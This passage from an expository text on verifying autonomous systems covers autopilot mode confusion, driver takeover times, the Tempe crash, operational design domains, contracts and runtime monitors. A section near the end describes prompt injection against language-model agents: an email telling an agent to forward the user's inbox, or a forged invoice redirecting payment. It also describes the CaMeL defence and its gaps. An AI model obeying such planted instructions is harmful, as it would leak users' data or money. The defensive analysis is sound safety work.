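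The captain adjusted the rate of climb a tenth of a second after the switch, too soon to have noticed it. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute, and levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened. He said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

Rushby finds this fault by comparing two small models. The model of the autopilot records its climbing mode and whether capture is armed. The model of the pilot records only whether he believes a limit is in force. He starts believing it when he arms capture and stops when the aircraft arrives. A model checker then looks for a state in which the pilot's belief is wrong. It found this one in a quarter of a second:

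| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Will level off | Pilot expects it to level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climb | No | No | Yes |

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the fault by hand, and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change to his model, the checker found a new problem. If the pilot set the aircraft to hold its present altitude, the autopilot would unexpectedly disarm capture. After Rushby fixed that, the checker found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would think he had cancelled the limit, but the aircraft would still level off. After one more change, the two models matched in every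 state. The manual analysis had missed one of these problems even though there were only seven states.

Rushby then made the pilot forgetful by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many errors. Rushby next added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action. With the light, the pilot was never wrong about the result of his own action, though this holds only for pilots who look at the light. A designer can use the same method to compare displays before building them.

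In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a similar method, which compares the machine with the information its display and manual give the user. It looks for states in which the user is wrong about the mode, mode changes the user has not been told about, and changes the user expects but the machine will not make. They later developed an algorithm for finding the simplest display and instructions that do not cause such errors. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review other work of this kind.

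These methods weaken the claim that people are hard to model. A plausible guess at what pilots believe is enough to expose a fault in an autopilot's design, without a full model of the pilot's mind. Proving that the autopilot will never surprise a pilot is much harder. Rushby notes that his approach does not cover an operator who has trouble recalling the right mental model or has too many other demands on their attention.

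### The hardest cases and the least practice

Even an operator who always knows which mode the system is in may be unable to do the work that automation leaves her. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the ones they could not work out.

The operator of an automated plant also gets little practice controlling it by hand. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching the plant may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She usually takes over after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than usual.

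An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge writes that people who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

People are poorly suited to watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites studies by Norman Mackworth as showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Alarms can detect faults instead, but someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

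Engineers often install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so she thinks training should teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least experience of handling problems. She concludes that the response to failures that develop within a few seconds has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

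Her paper draws on earlier studies and contains no experiment of its own. Research on driverless cars has since tested part of the argument.

### How long drivers take to respond

At SAE level 3, a car asks its driver to take over when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. The time budget is the time between the request and that limit. Takeover time is the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) explains that researchers generally detect this input when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

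*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. It collected 520 mean or median take-over times, each for a group of drivers in one set of conditions. According to Liang and colleagues, these ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

The drivers in the slowest group may not have been slow in general, because the experimenters had given them a 60-second countdown and they had no reason to hurry. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over. These times therefore partly measure how quickly drivers think they need to act.

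Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when they had no device in their hands, when they were not looking at something else, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice fits Bainbridge's argument. It also suggests that the experiments may underestimate takeover times on the road, because someone who owns a reliable car may go a year without a takeover.

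Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some individuals could have taken much longer than their group's mean, and that collisions are outliers. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses.

In one study that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, a budget equal to the average would be too short for 42 per cent of them. A budget of 8 seconds would be too short for 4 per cent, and 10 seconds, which one earlier review considered adequate, would be too short for 1.2 per cent. With a normal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, that last figure would be only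 0.1 per cent.

If such a car requested a takeover every 100 hours and 1.2 per cent of responses were late, there would be one late response about every 8,400 hours. Many late responses would do no harm, but the failure rate that Sifakis considers tolerable is one in 100 million hours. To make late responses that rare, the time budget would have to be about 28 seconds, and at 100 km/h the car would have to predict trouble about 770 metres ahead. These figures assume that the lognormal curve is accurate for one driver in a million, which no experiment with a few dozen people can show.

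With a longer time budget, drivers may treat an early takeover request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose adapting the budget to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. The car would then have to estimate the driver's hidden state, and some drivers would still take much longer than predicted.

### The Tempe crash

Takeover studies measure how people respond to a request to take control, but the operator at the wheel of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had to notice a problem without one. The car was driving itself on the night of 18 March 2018 when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road.

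The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions whenever the classification changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised that a collision was imminent, but it then delayed braking for one second, a delay the developers had added because of false alarms. The operator heard a warning only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

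The investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about a second before the impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and rarely reviewed its recordings of operators at work.

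Bainbridge's argument explains part of this. The company gave one person the job of watching for rare failures, hour after hour, and its software relied on her doing it. But the investigators thought she would probably have reacted in time had she been watching the road, and the crash does not show that a person who was trying to watch would have failed. A safety argument can depend heavily on an assumption about a person. An engineer who assumed an attentive operator could have concluded that the one-second delay was acceptable.

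### One operator and several robots

Employers usually want one operator to look after several machines. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for the number, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If each of the hospital's robots can work for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, it takes up two of every twelve minutes of the operator's time. One operator can therefore handle at most six robots, a number called the fan-out.

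This works only if the requests arrive at exact two-minute intervals. If both times vary randomly around their averages, as standard queueing theory assumes, a robot waits nearly three minutes on average before help begins, and about one request in five waits more than five minutes. The operator is still idle 19 per cent of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help. With four robots, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a hospital that cares about delays should stay well below it.

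Requests are even harder to handle when they have a common cause. If a lift breaks down and all six robots request help at once, the last robot waits about ten minutes.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had this problem. Its remote assistants answer requests from the cars, which keep control of the driving. The company said in early 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. By the fan-out formula, if every car were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, a car would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests. That seems manageable on a normal day, but in December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm this. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark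 signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion.

### Asking for help in time

Designers can try to make the machine ask for help before it is too late, and in 2014 Wenchao Li and colleagues showed how to synthesise a controller that does this. Their method starts with a specification that no controller can guarantee on its own, such as the left turn across the path of an oncoming car. The synthesis tool builds a graph of the moves by which the environment could make the controller violate the specification. It then looks for a set of moves to cut so that the environment can no longer force a violation. Each cut is an assumption about the environment, such as "the oncoming car clears the junction", which the finished system monitors as it runs.

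If an assumption is about to fail, the system has to alert the driver at least T steps before anything can go wrong. It must also avoid calling her more than necessary, so the tool chooses the cuts that require the least intervention from her. The guarantee then assumes that the driver always responds within T steps and drives safely once she has taken over. As the takeover studies show, any practical value of T will be too short for some drivers. A large T can also make the problem unsolvable, because some dangers cannot be detected that far ahead.

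Adjustable autonomy lets control pass back and forth during a task. In 2002 Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe described agents that ask a person for a decision, wait for a while, and take the decision back if no answer comes. Suppose the hospital robot is blocked. Its operator's choice would be worth 10 points, its own choice would be worth 6 on average, and each minute of waiting loses 1 point. If the operator is at her desk, she takes another two minutes to answer on average, however long the robot has already waited. Waiting for her then loses 2 points on average, but her choice is worth 4 points more than the robot's, so waiting is worthwhile.

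But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she has gone home. Each minute of silence makes this more likely. After about 4.4 minutes the chance reaches 50 per cent, the expected gain falls to 1 point a minute, and the robot should decide for itself. If she really takes five minutes to answer when she is there, the robot should not have asked her at all. The calculation is easy, but designers need good estimates of how their operators behave, and a new operator may behave differently.

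Another way to adjust autonomy is to give the machine more of the work when the operator is busy. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse in which a computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control. People may not accept this help when they need it most. In 1972 H. W. Sinaiko reported that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. The operator also has to know which tasks the computer has taken over, so each transfer of control can cause mode confusion.

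Better displays can reduce that confusion, but Bainbridge doubts that the easiest display to read is always the best. People remember information better when they have had to think about it. An operator who never has to think about what the screen shows may learn little about the process and so be less able to deal with a fault.

### Approving what software agents do

Software agents that write and run programs often ask the user's permission before they change a file or execute a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. That could mean that most of the requests were harmless, or that people had stopped reading them. A researcher could find out which by including some harmful requests and counting how many of them users rejected.

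People are likely to miss rare dangers. If an agent makes 100 requests an hour and one in a thousand is harmful, its user will see a harmful one about every ten hours. Inserting fake harmful requests to keep the user alert might backfire. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system.

Experienced users tend to stop approving each action. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to supervising the agent and stepping in when necessary.

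That reading is plausible, and it suggests that people do not simply become careless. But these are a company's figures about its own product, and people who use an agent for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who give up early. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. A user who stops an agent over an awkward variable name may still miss the command that deletes her backups.

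### Faults that people recover from

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance is an indispensable asset, though engineers too often treat it as a liability to eliminate or control. In its view, few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work without people who adapt them to circumstances.

In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots unable to move the control surfaces. They had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible. The crew found that they could steer a little by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and a training pilot who was travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City and crashed on the runway,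 and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. No design-time check would have credited the crew with the ability to steer this way, because nobody had specified it.

It is hard to know how common such recoveries are, because investigators write long reports about crashes but few people record when an operator prevents one. Counting only accidents therefore makes operators look less useful than they are, though counting only famous rescues would be just as misleading.

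Time explains much of the difference between Sioux City and Tempe. The crew of Flight 232 had about 44 minutes to experiment, and the operator in Tempe had less than six seconds. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure, but are less effective under it. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for systems that need a correct human response within seconds, because designers cannot guarantee that response. It is much weaker for a machine that can stop safely and wait, as a delivery robot usually can. An aircraft cannot stop, but its crew may have enough time to find a solution that its designers never considered.

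## Restricting the task and dividing the system into checkable parts

If engineers cannot verify a robot for every situation, they can first reduce the problem to a size that verification methods can handle. They can limit where and when the robot works, and they can divide its software into parts and verify each separately. Harel and Marron (2021) write in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* that even the best verification methods succeed only on single components or on greatly simplified models of a whole system.

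### Choosing where the system may work

An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition for cars that covers surroundings, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as other vehicles.

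The hospital might write its robot's domain like this:

| Condition | How the robot could check it |
|---|---|
| It is in the corridor between the pharmacy and the ward | Compare its position with a map |
| The time is between 10 pm and 6 am | Read a clock |
| At most two trolleys are in the corridor | Count them with badge readers on the doors |
| No members of the public are in the corridor | Recognise visitors on camera |
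| The floor is dry | Detect wheel slip |
| The load is at most 50 kg | Weigh it |

The robot can predict when it will break the first two conditions, so it can return to its dock by 5:50 am. It cannot predict a wet floor, and by the time its wheels slip, it has already left its domain at full speed. To enforce the rule about visitors, the robot has to use its camera to tell a visitor from a nurse in ordinary clothes, which is the kind of perception problem the restriction was supposed to avoid. Locks on the doors would be more reliable, but they would not keep visitors out if someone held a door open.

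Leahy and colleagues add that a system may be outside its domain, or inside it but using an inaccurate model of it. They regard telling these cases apart as an open problem. Even when a monitor correctly detects weak brakes, designers have to choose whether the vehicle should stop altogether, brake earlier, or keep to easier roads, and verify that response too.

The restrictions greatly reduce the number of cases to check. In the count of arrangements on the hospital floor, each mover multiplies the total by 400:

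| Conditions | Arrangements | Time to check at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Public corridor, five movers | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 47 days |
| Closed corridor, two trolleys | 64 million | 0.06 seconds |
| Closed corridor, one trolley | 160,000 | 0.0002 seconds |

Closing the corridor also caps the number of movers, so engineers no longer need a proof that covers any number of them. It keeps out the child riding a trolley down the ramp, as long as the doors stay shut.

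The drawback is that the robot works only eight hours in 24. If requests arrive evenly through the day, porters still have to carry two thirds of the deliveries, and more if most requests come during the day. The hospital could instead close the corridor permanently and send visitors another way, but this would inconvenience them. With a limit of one trolley, porters would have to queue at the door.

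Geofencing has the same effect for road vehicles by confining them to a mapped area. Sifakis and Harel attribute most of the difficulty of autonomy to unreliable perception and unpredictable surroundings, and argue that a geofence reduces both. Fewer kinds of interaction can occur inside it, and the operator can install equipment that helps the vehicle perceive. European law already allows such equipment for automated valet parking, which the European Commission defines as a feature that works within an operational design domain and may use external markers and sensors to locate the car.

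Autonomous vehicles restricted to a mapped area can still meet situations that are hard to predict. Harel and Marron list spoken or signalled police instructions, badly marked diversions, passengers' medical emergencies and unpredictable cyclists, all of which can occur within a few well-mapped streets. To exclude these too, a company would have to restrict its vehicles almost as tightly as a railway restricts trains.

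Regulators have not yet agreed on how to describe these domains. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, which records the responsible working group's plans, the original rules included no taxonomy for describing operational design domains. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same streets differently, which would make their safety claims harder to compare.

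### Three levels of control

Engineers can also divide the agent's decisions by time scale. Sifakis and Harel describe a three-level hierarchy. For the hospital robot, the lowest level pursues short-term goals such as avoiding obstacles, and might run ten times a second. The middle level carries out manoeuvres that take several seconds, such as passing an oncoming trolley in a doorway. The highest level pursues the delivery, which takes minutes.

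Sifakis and Harel think the middle level is the hardest. Short-term goals have strict deadlines, but engineers can usually state them precisely and achieve them with established control theory. Long-term goals can be complicated, but a robot can safely take another second to choose its route. A manoeuvre combines both difficulties, because the robot has to commit before it knows what the trolley will do, finish within a limited time, and remain able to back out safely if the trolley behaves unexpectedly.

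This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, but the earlier examples fit it. The left turn across traffic, the overtaking rule and the robot holding the lift door are all manoeuvres.

Engineers can verify each level separately, but the levels also have to work together. For example, a manoeuvre that requires speeding up must be compatible with the distance the lowest level keeps from obstacles, and a new destination may arrive mid-manoeuvre. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a detailed architecture of this kind, called 4D/RCS. In 2023 Sifakis and Harel knew of no full application of it beyond modest demonstrations.

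### A contract between the planner and the brakes

To combine proofs about separate parts, engineers need to state what each part requires of the others. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behaviour that must hold whenever the assumption is true. Engineers verify that each component meets its contract, and then that every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from the operational design domain.

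Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote contracts of this kind for cars. A simplified version works for the hospital robot, which chooses its speed every tenth of a second:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | The floor is dry and the load is at most 50 kg | On command, the robot slows by 1.5 metres per second every second until it stops |
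| Planner | The brakes work as guaranteed, the distance *f* ahead is free, and nothing enters it | The robot can always stop within the free distance |

At speed *v*, with deceleration *b* = 1.5, the robot needs a braking distance of B(*v*) = *v*²/2*b*. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, that is 0.75 metres. In each cycle, the planner may choose a new speed *v*′ only if

*d* + B(*v*′) ≤ *f*

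where *d* is the distance the robot travels during the cycle. Suppose that the robot is at top speed with 0.85 metres free. Another cycle at that speed would use 0.15 metres and leave it needing 0.75 metres to stop, for a total of 0.90. The planner therefore has to brake.

The proof has two steps. First, the planner always has a permitted choice. If the robot can stop within *f* at the start of a cycle, full braking satisfies the condition, because the distance covered in that cycle plus the remaining braking distance equals the original braking distance. In the example, these distances are 0.1425 and 0.6075 metres, which add up to 0.75. Second, any permitted choice leaves at least B(*v*′) of free space, so the robot can still stop when the next cycle begins. Therefore, if the robot can stop at the start of its journey, it can stop at every later moment.

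The proof does not depend on how the brake controller works internally, so engineers can replace the controller with any other that meets the same contract. Checking the parts separately also keeps the models small. If the planner's model has 97,200 states and the brake controller's has 1,000, the separate checks cover 98,200 states, whereas a combined model could have 97.2 million.

If a cleaner has mopped the corridor and the robot can slow only half as quickly, it needs 1.5 metres to stop from top speed, but the planner has left it 0.75. The robot hits any obstacle at the end of that space at about 1.06 metres per second. Both components still meet their contracts, because the brake controller's guarantee does not cover wet floors and the planner's contract assumes that the brakes work as guaranteed, so the proof is still valid but does not apply to the wet corridor.

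Contracts can expose other faults before the robot moves. If the planner assumes normal braking with loads of up to 80 kg, engineers will see the mismatch with the brake controller's 50 kg limit when they compare the two contracts. A similar comparison could have helped with the vehicle that stuttered in a junction because its planner produced turns sharper than its steering controller allowed.

### From one vehicle to many

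In the 2022 paper, Bozga and Sifakis add a central coordinator that gives each car a stretch of road as its free space. The coordinator guarantees that these stretches never overlap, as long as every car has stayed within its own. Each car guarantees that it will stay within its stretch if, at the start of the cycle, it has enough room to stop there. Together, the two contracts imply that the cars never collide, however many there are.

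Ordinary roads have no such coordinator. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore let each car decide from what it can perceive nearby. They sort the situations a car may face into three types: following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. When merging or crossing, the car approaches slowly enough to stop before the conflict area and accelerates through only after checking that the way is clear. They prove that if all the cars start in a safe state, none will collide or break the traffic rules covered by the proof.

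This theorem is striking because it covers a whole traffic system with any number of vehicles. Sifakis and Harel cite undecidability as an obstacle to verifying such systems. The theorem avoids this obstacle by using the structure of traffic, in which each car needs to consider only the obstacle ahead and the vehicles whose routes may cross its own.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. A separate perception module must correctly describe the surroundings, every vehicle must obey the rules and never move backwards along its route, and stretches of ordinary road must separate the junctions. Bozga and Sifakis had not yet tested the method in simulation, and it did not cover U-turns or parking. The theorem therefore shows that a large number of vehicles does not prevent a proof, but it provides no guarantee for a city street where someone may reverse out of a driveway.

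### Safe parts, stuck whole

A system can be proved safe and still not achieve its purpose, as the four cars stuck at a four-way stop show. Each must give way to the car on its right, so none of them moves. No car hits another, and every car satisfies a contract that forbids entering the junction while another car has priority. The traffic system still fails, because its purpose is to get people through the junction.

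Bozga and Sifakis recognise in their 2022 paper that safety contracts do not rule out such a jam, so they add a second pair of contracts to ensure progress. A car must move if its free space exceeds some minimum, and if every car has stopped, the coordinator must give at least one of them that much space. With the acceleration, braking and cycle time in their example, the minimum is about 2.2 metres. This guarantees only that some car moves, so one car could still wait forever while others pass.

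Their traffic rules for an all-way stop deal with the waiting more directly. The car that has waited longest goes first, and ties go to the car at the entry with the higher fixed priority. If the designers rank all four entries, the cars no longer wait for one another in a circle. But all the cars have to follow the same rule, which is easier to arrange for one company's fleet than for a mix of fleets and human drivers.

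Sifakis and Harel use the four-way stop to argue that engineers cannot easily prevent harmful interactions at design time. If each of the four cars is waiting, crossing or gone, the model has only 81 states, and a model checker would find the jam at once. But someone first has to think of building the joint model and checking whether every car gets through. With dozens of kinds of vehicle and manoeuvre, the number of combinations that might need such a check grows quickly.

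The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a similar problem on real streets. A single driverless taxi that stops to wait for a remote assistant's advice seems cautious, but many of Waymo's cars needed advice at once, and some blocked junctions. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that the cut affected signals across a third of the city and that Waymo suspended its service there until the following evening.

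In contract terms, the cars' ability to keep moving depended on the assumption that someone would answer promptly. That assumption can fail for the fleet even if it holds for any one car. Contracts between a car and its assistants would reveal this problem only if they included the fleet's total number of requests.

### Learned perception with checkable decisions

The planner's contract assumes that the space ahead is free, and in most autonomous systems a neural network has to check that it is. Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid design, in which learned components interpret images and conventional software, built from an explicit model, makes the decisions. The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Bozga and Sifakis (2024) note that end-to-end systems are simpler and cheaper to develop, but such systems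 have no comparable part that could be proved correct. Modular systems are easier to verify, although errors can compound from one module to the next and useful information can be lost between them.

Because nobody can prove that a neural network will always recognise a person, Sifakis and Harel suggest relative verification, in which engineers assume that the learned parts are correct and prove that the rest of the system is correct under that assumption. Engineers also have to define what "correct" means for a learned part, and Sifakis and Harel expect that definition to be probabilistic.

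The result is only as strong as that probability. Suppose the robot's planner provably never hits a person the camera detects, but the camera misses one person in 100,000. A robot that meets 200 people a day would miss someone about every 500 days, and a group of hospitals with 100 such robots would average one miss every five days. Most of these misses would end harmlessly, because the person would step aside or the robot would be heading elsewhere, but the proof about the planner doesn't reduce their number.

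Taking several images may help less than it seems to. If the camera missed a person in 1 per cent of images, and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five images in a row once in 10 billion attempts. But a patient under a grey blanket may be equally hard to recognise in all five.

### Verifying what the agent decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, separate the decisions from perception in a different way. They verify the choices an agent makes given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Their agents are rational agents, programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. For such a program, the usual safety requirement

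□¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens, becomes

□B¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The agent must never knowingly choose something unsafe.

The method starts by listing every kind of information that perception could give the agent. A model checker then runs the agent's program with all possible combinations of this information, so the engineers do not need a model of the corridor. If the hospital robot uses ten yes-or-no reports, such as "doorway clear" and "battery low", to decide whether to enter a doorway, there are 1,024 combinations to check for each decision, however many cells the floor has. Where the tools allow it, the checker examines the actual program instead of a simplified model. Engineers can then add explicit assumptions about the world to derive further conclusions, or combine proofs about several agents.

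Dennis and colleagues applied this method to urban search and rescue, satellites, and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Such case studies verify only the agent's decisions. For example, a proof about the cruise control can show that the agent never chooses to speed up when it believes this is unsafe, but not that the car keeps a safe distance on the road.

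The difference from relative verification appears when perception fails. Suppose the camera reports that a doorway is clear, the robot enters, and it hits a trolley. A relative proof that the robot avoids collisions does not cover this case, because it assumes the camera's report is correct. A proof about the agent's decisions still applies, and shows that the robot chose correctly given that report. Such a proof does not prevent the collision, but it helps investigators locate the fault in perception. It also helps a regulator who wants to know whether the agent would decide as a trained operator would with the same information.

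The method suits agents whose possible decisions are limited. Sifakis notes that such agents usually select from a library of plans written in advance, whereas the architecture he proposes computes new plans as it runs. A fixed library gives engineers a definite set of choices to verify, but leaves the agent less able to handle situations its designers did not foresee.

### Where the uncertainty goes

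A sceptic can object that these methods only move the hard part of the problem into the assumptions. After dividing the system, engineers know that the robot will not hit anyone, provided that the floor is dry, the camera data is accurate and nobody steps into the free space. But these conditions are what they were worried about before the division.

Stating the assumptions separately lets engineers work on each one, although the objection is right that a proof cannot make them true. Engineers can measure braking on wet floors, and if the robot still slows by 0.75 metres per second every second, they can put that figure into the contract and allow 1.5 metres for stopping. The proof then covers wet floors, but the robot has to move more cautiously. They can also monitor some assumptions while the robot works, such as the weight of its load. Dennis and colleagues point out that in whole-system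 models, assumptions about the world may be buried so deeply that even the modellers overlook them.

Measuring how often each assumption fails also gives a rough limit on the remaining risk. If a proof needs five assumptions and each fails on one trip in 1,000, no more than one trip in 200 will have a failure, even if the failures are related. The limit covers only the listed assumptions. It is also hard to measure how often the camera is wrong, because someone has to find out what was really there. Dividing a system therefore helps most when the assumptions concern loads, speeds and braking distances, and least when they concern the behaviour of strangers.

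### Dividing up language-model agents

Designers of software agents are also moving from single end-to-end models to architectures with separate modules for perception, reasoning, decision-making and memory, according to Sifakis's 2026 paper. A common component is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up information in a store of documents or data before it answers.

Dividing a system into modules can make it less reliable if errors pass from one module to the next. Sifakis gives the example of translating customers' requests into database queries, which he says language models generally do with less than 90 per cent accuracy. At 90 per cent, a task that needs ten correct queries would succeed about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming that errors are independent and nothing catches them. If a checker detected every wrong query, and a second attempt were also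 right 90 per cent of the time, each step would succeed 99 per cent of the time and the whole task about 90 per cent. A modular design provides places for such checks, but someone still has to build a checker that can recognise a wrong query.

It is also hard to write a contract for retrieval. The obvious guarantee is that the module returns everything relevant to the request, but nobody has a general definition of "relevant" that a program could check. Sifakis compares two kinds of retrieval and considers neither satisfactory for autonomous agents. Systems that search by similarity of meaning handle large amounts of text efficiently, but cannot justify returning a particular passage. Systems that search a graph of explicit relationships are more precise and easier to interpret, but they need precise queries, so the agent must already know what matters. New protocols for connecting agents,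 such as MCP and A2A, let them exchange messages but do not ensure that the exchanges are reliable.

Contracts are easier to enforce when they concern what an agent may do with information. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a design that protects agents against prompt injection. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. An email that contains instructions to forward the user's inbox to a stranger therefore cannot add that step to the program.

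On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The guarantee holds even if both language models are manipulated, so it is stronger than training a model to follow an order of priority. But it covers only the actions the policy restricts. A deceptive email can still lead the second model to produce a false summary, and if the policy allows the agent to send money to any address found in an invoice, an attacker can get paid by forging one.

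## Monitoring the system and overriding it while it runs

Engineers can check the actions of robots, cars and aircraft just before they happen, much as CaMeL does for software agents. In runtime assurance, an unverified controller runs while a monitor checks what it is about to do and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when necessary.

### Why one situation is easier to check than all of them

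In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses two sorting programs to explain the advantage of monitoring. Engineers have verified a slow program but cannot verify a faster, more complicated one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible starting orders, so nobody could test the fast program on all of them, but checking that one finished list is in order takes 19 comparisons.

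Sha therefore runs the fast program first. A small verified program lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

There is often no quick way to tell whether a robot's command is good, let alone the best one. Sha instead checks whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine, and blocks the command if recovery is in doubt.

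A verification program that lists every arrangement of the hospital floor has to go through 4.1 × 10¹⁵ of them. A monitor checks only the current arrangement, ten times a second, to see whether the robot could still stop before reaching any of the five movers. Engineers still have to prove in advance that stopping works from every state the monitor accepts, but that proof is much simpler than one about delivering medicine.

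### Handing over and handing back

The monitor, the switch and the trusted controller together form a guard. In the arrangement that Sifakis and Harel recommend for hazards that are difficult to predict, the guard treats the untrusted controller as a black box. For the hospital robot, it could work like this:

1. The untrusted controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes a command such as "continue at full speed".
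2. The monitor predicts the robot's state at the end of the cycle and checks whether the robot could still stop safely from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command to the wheels. If not, the switch rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the trusted controller takes over and brakes.
5. When the danger has passed, the switch returns control to the untrusted controller.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two ways for a guard to return control to the untrusted controller. An unlatched guard returns control as soon as the robot is safe again. The untrusted controller may then speed up at once and trigger the guard again, so that the robot jerks forwards and brakes several times a second. A latched guard keeps control until a separate condition holds, for example until the robot has stood still for two seconds or an operator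 has released it.

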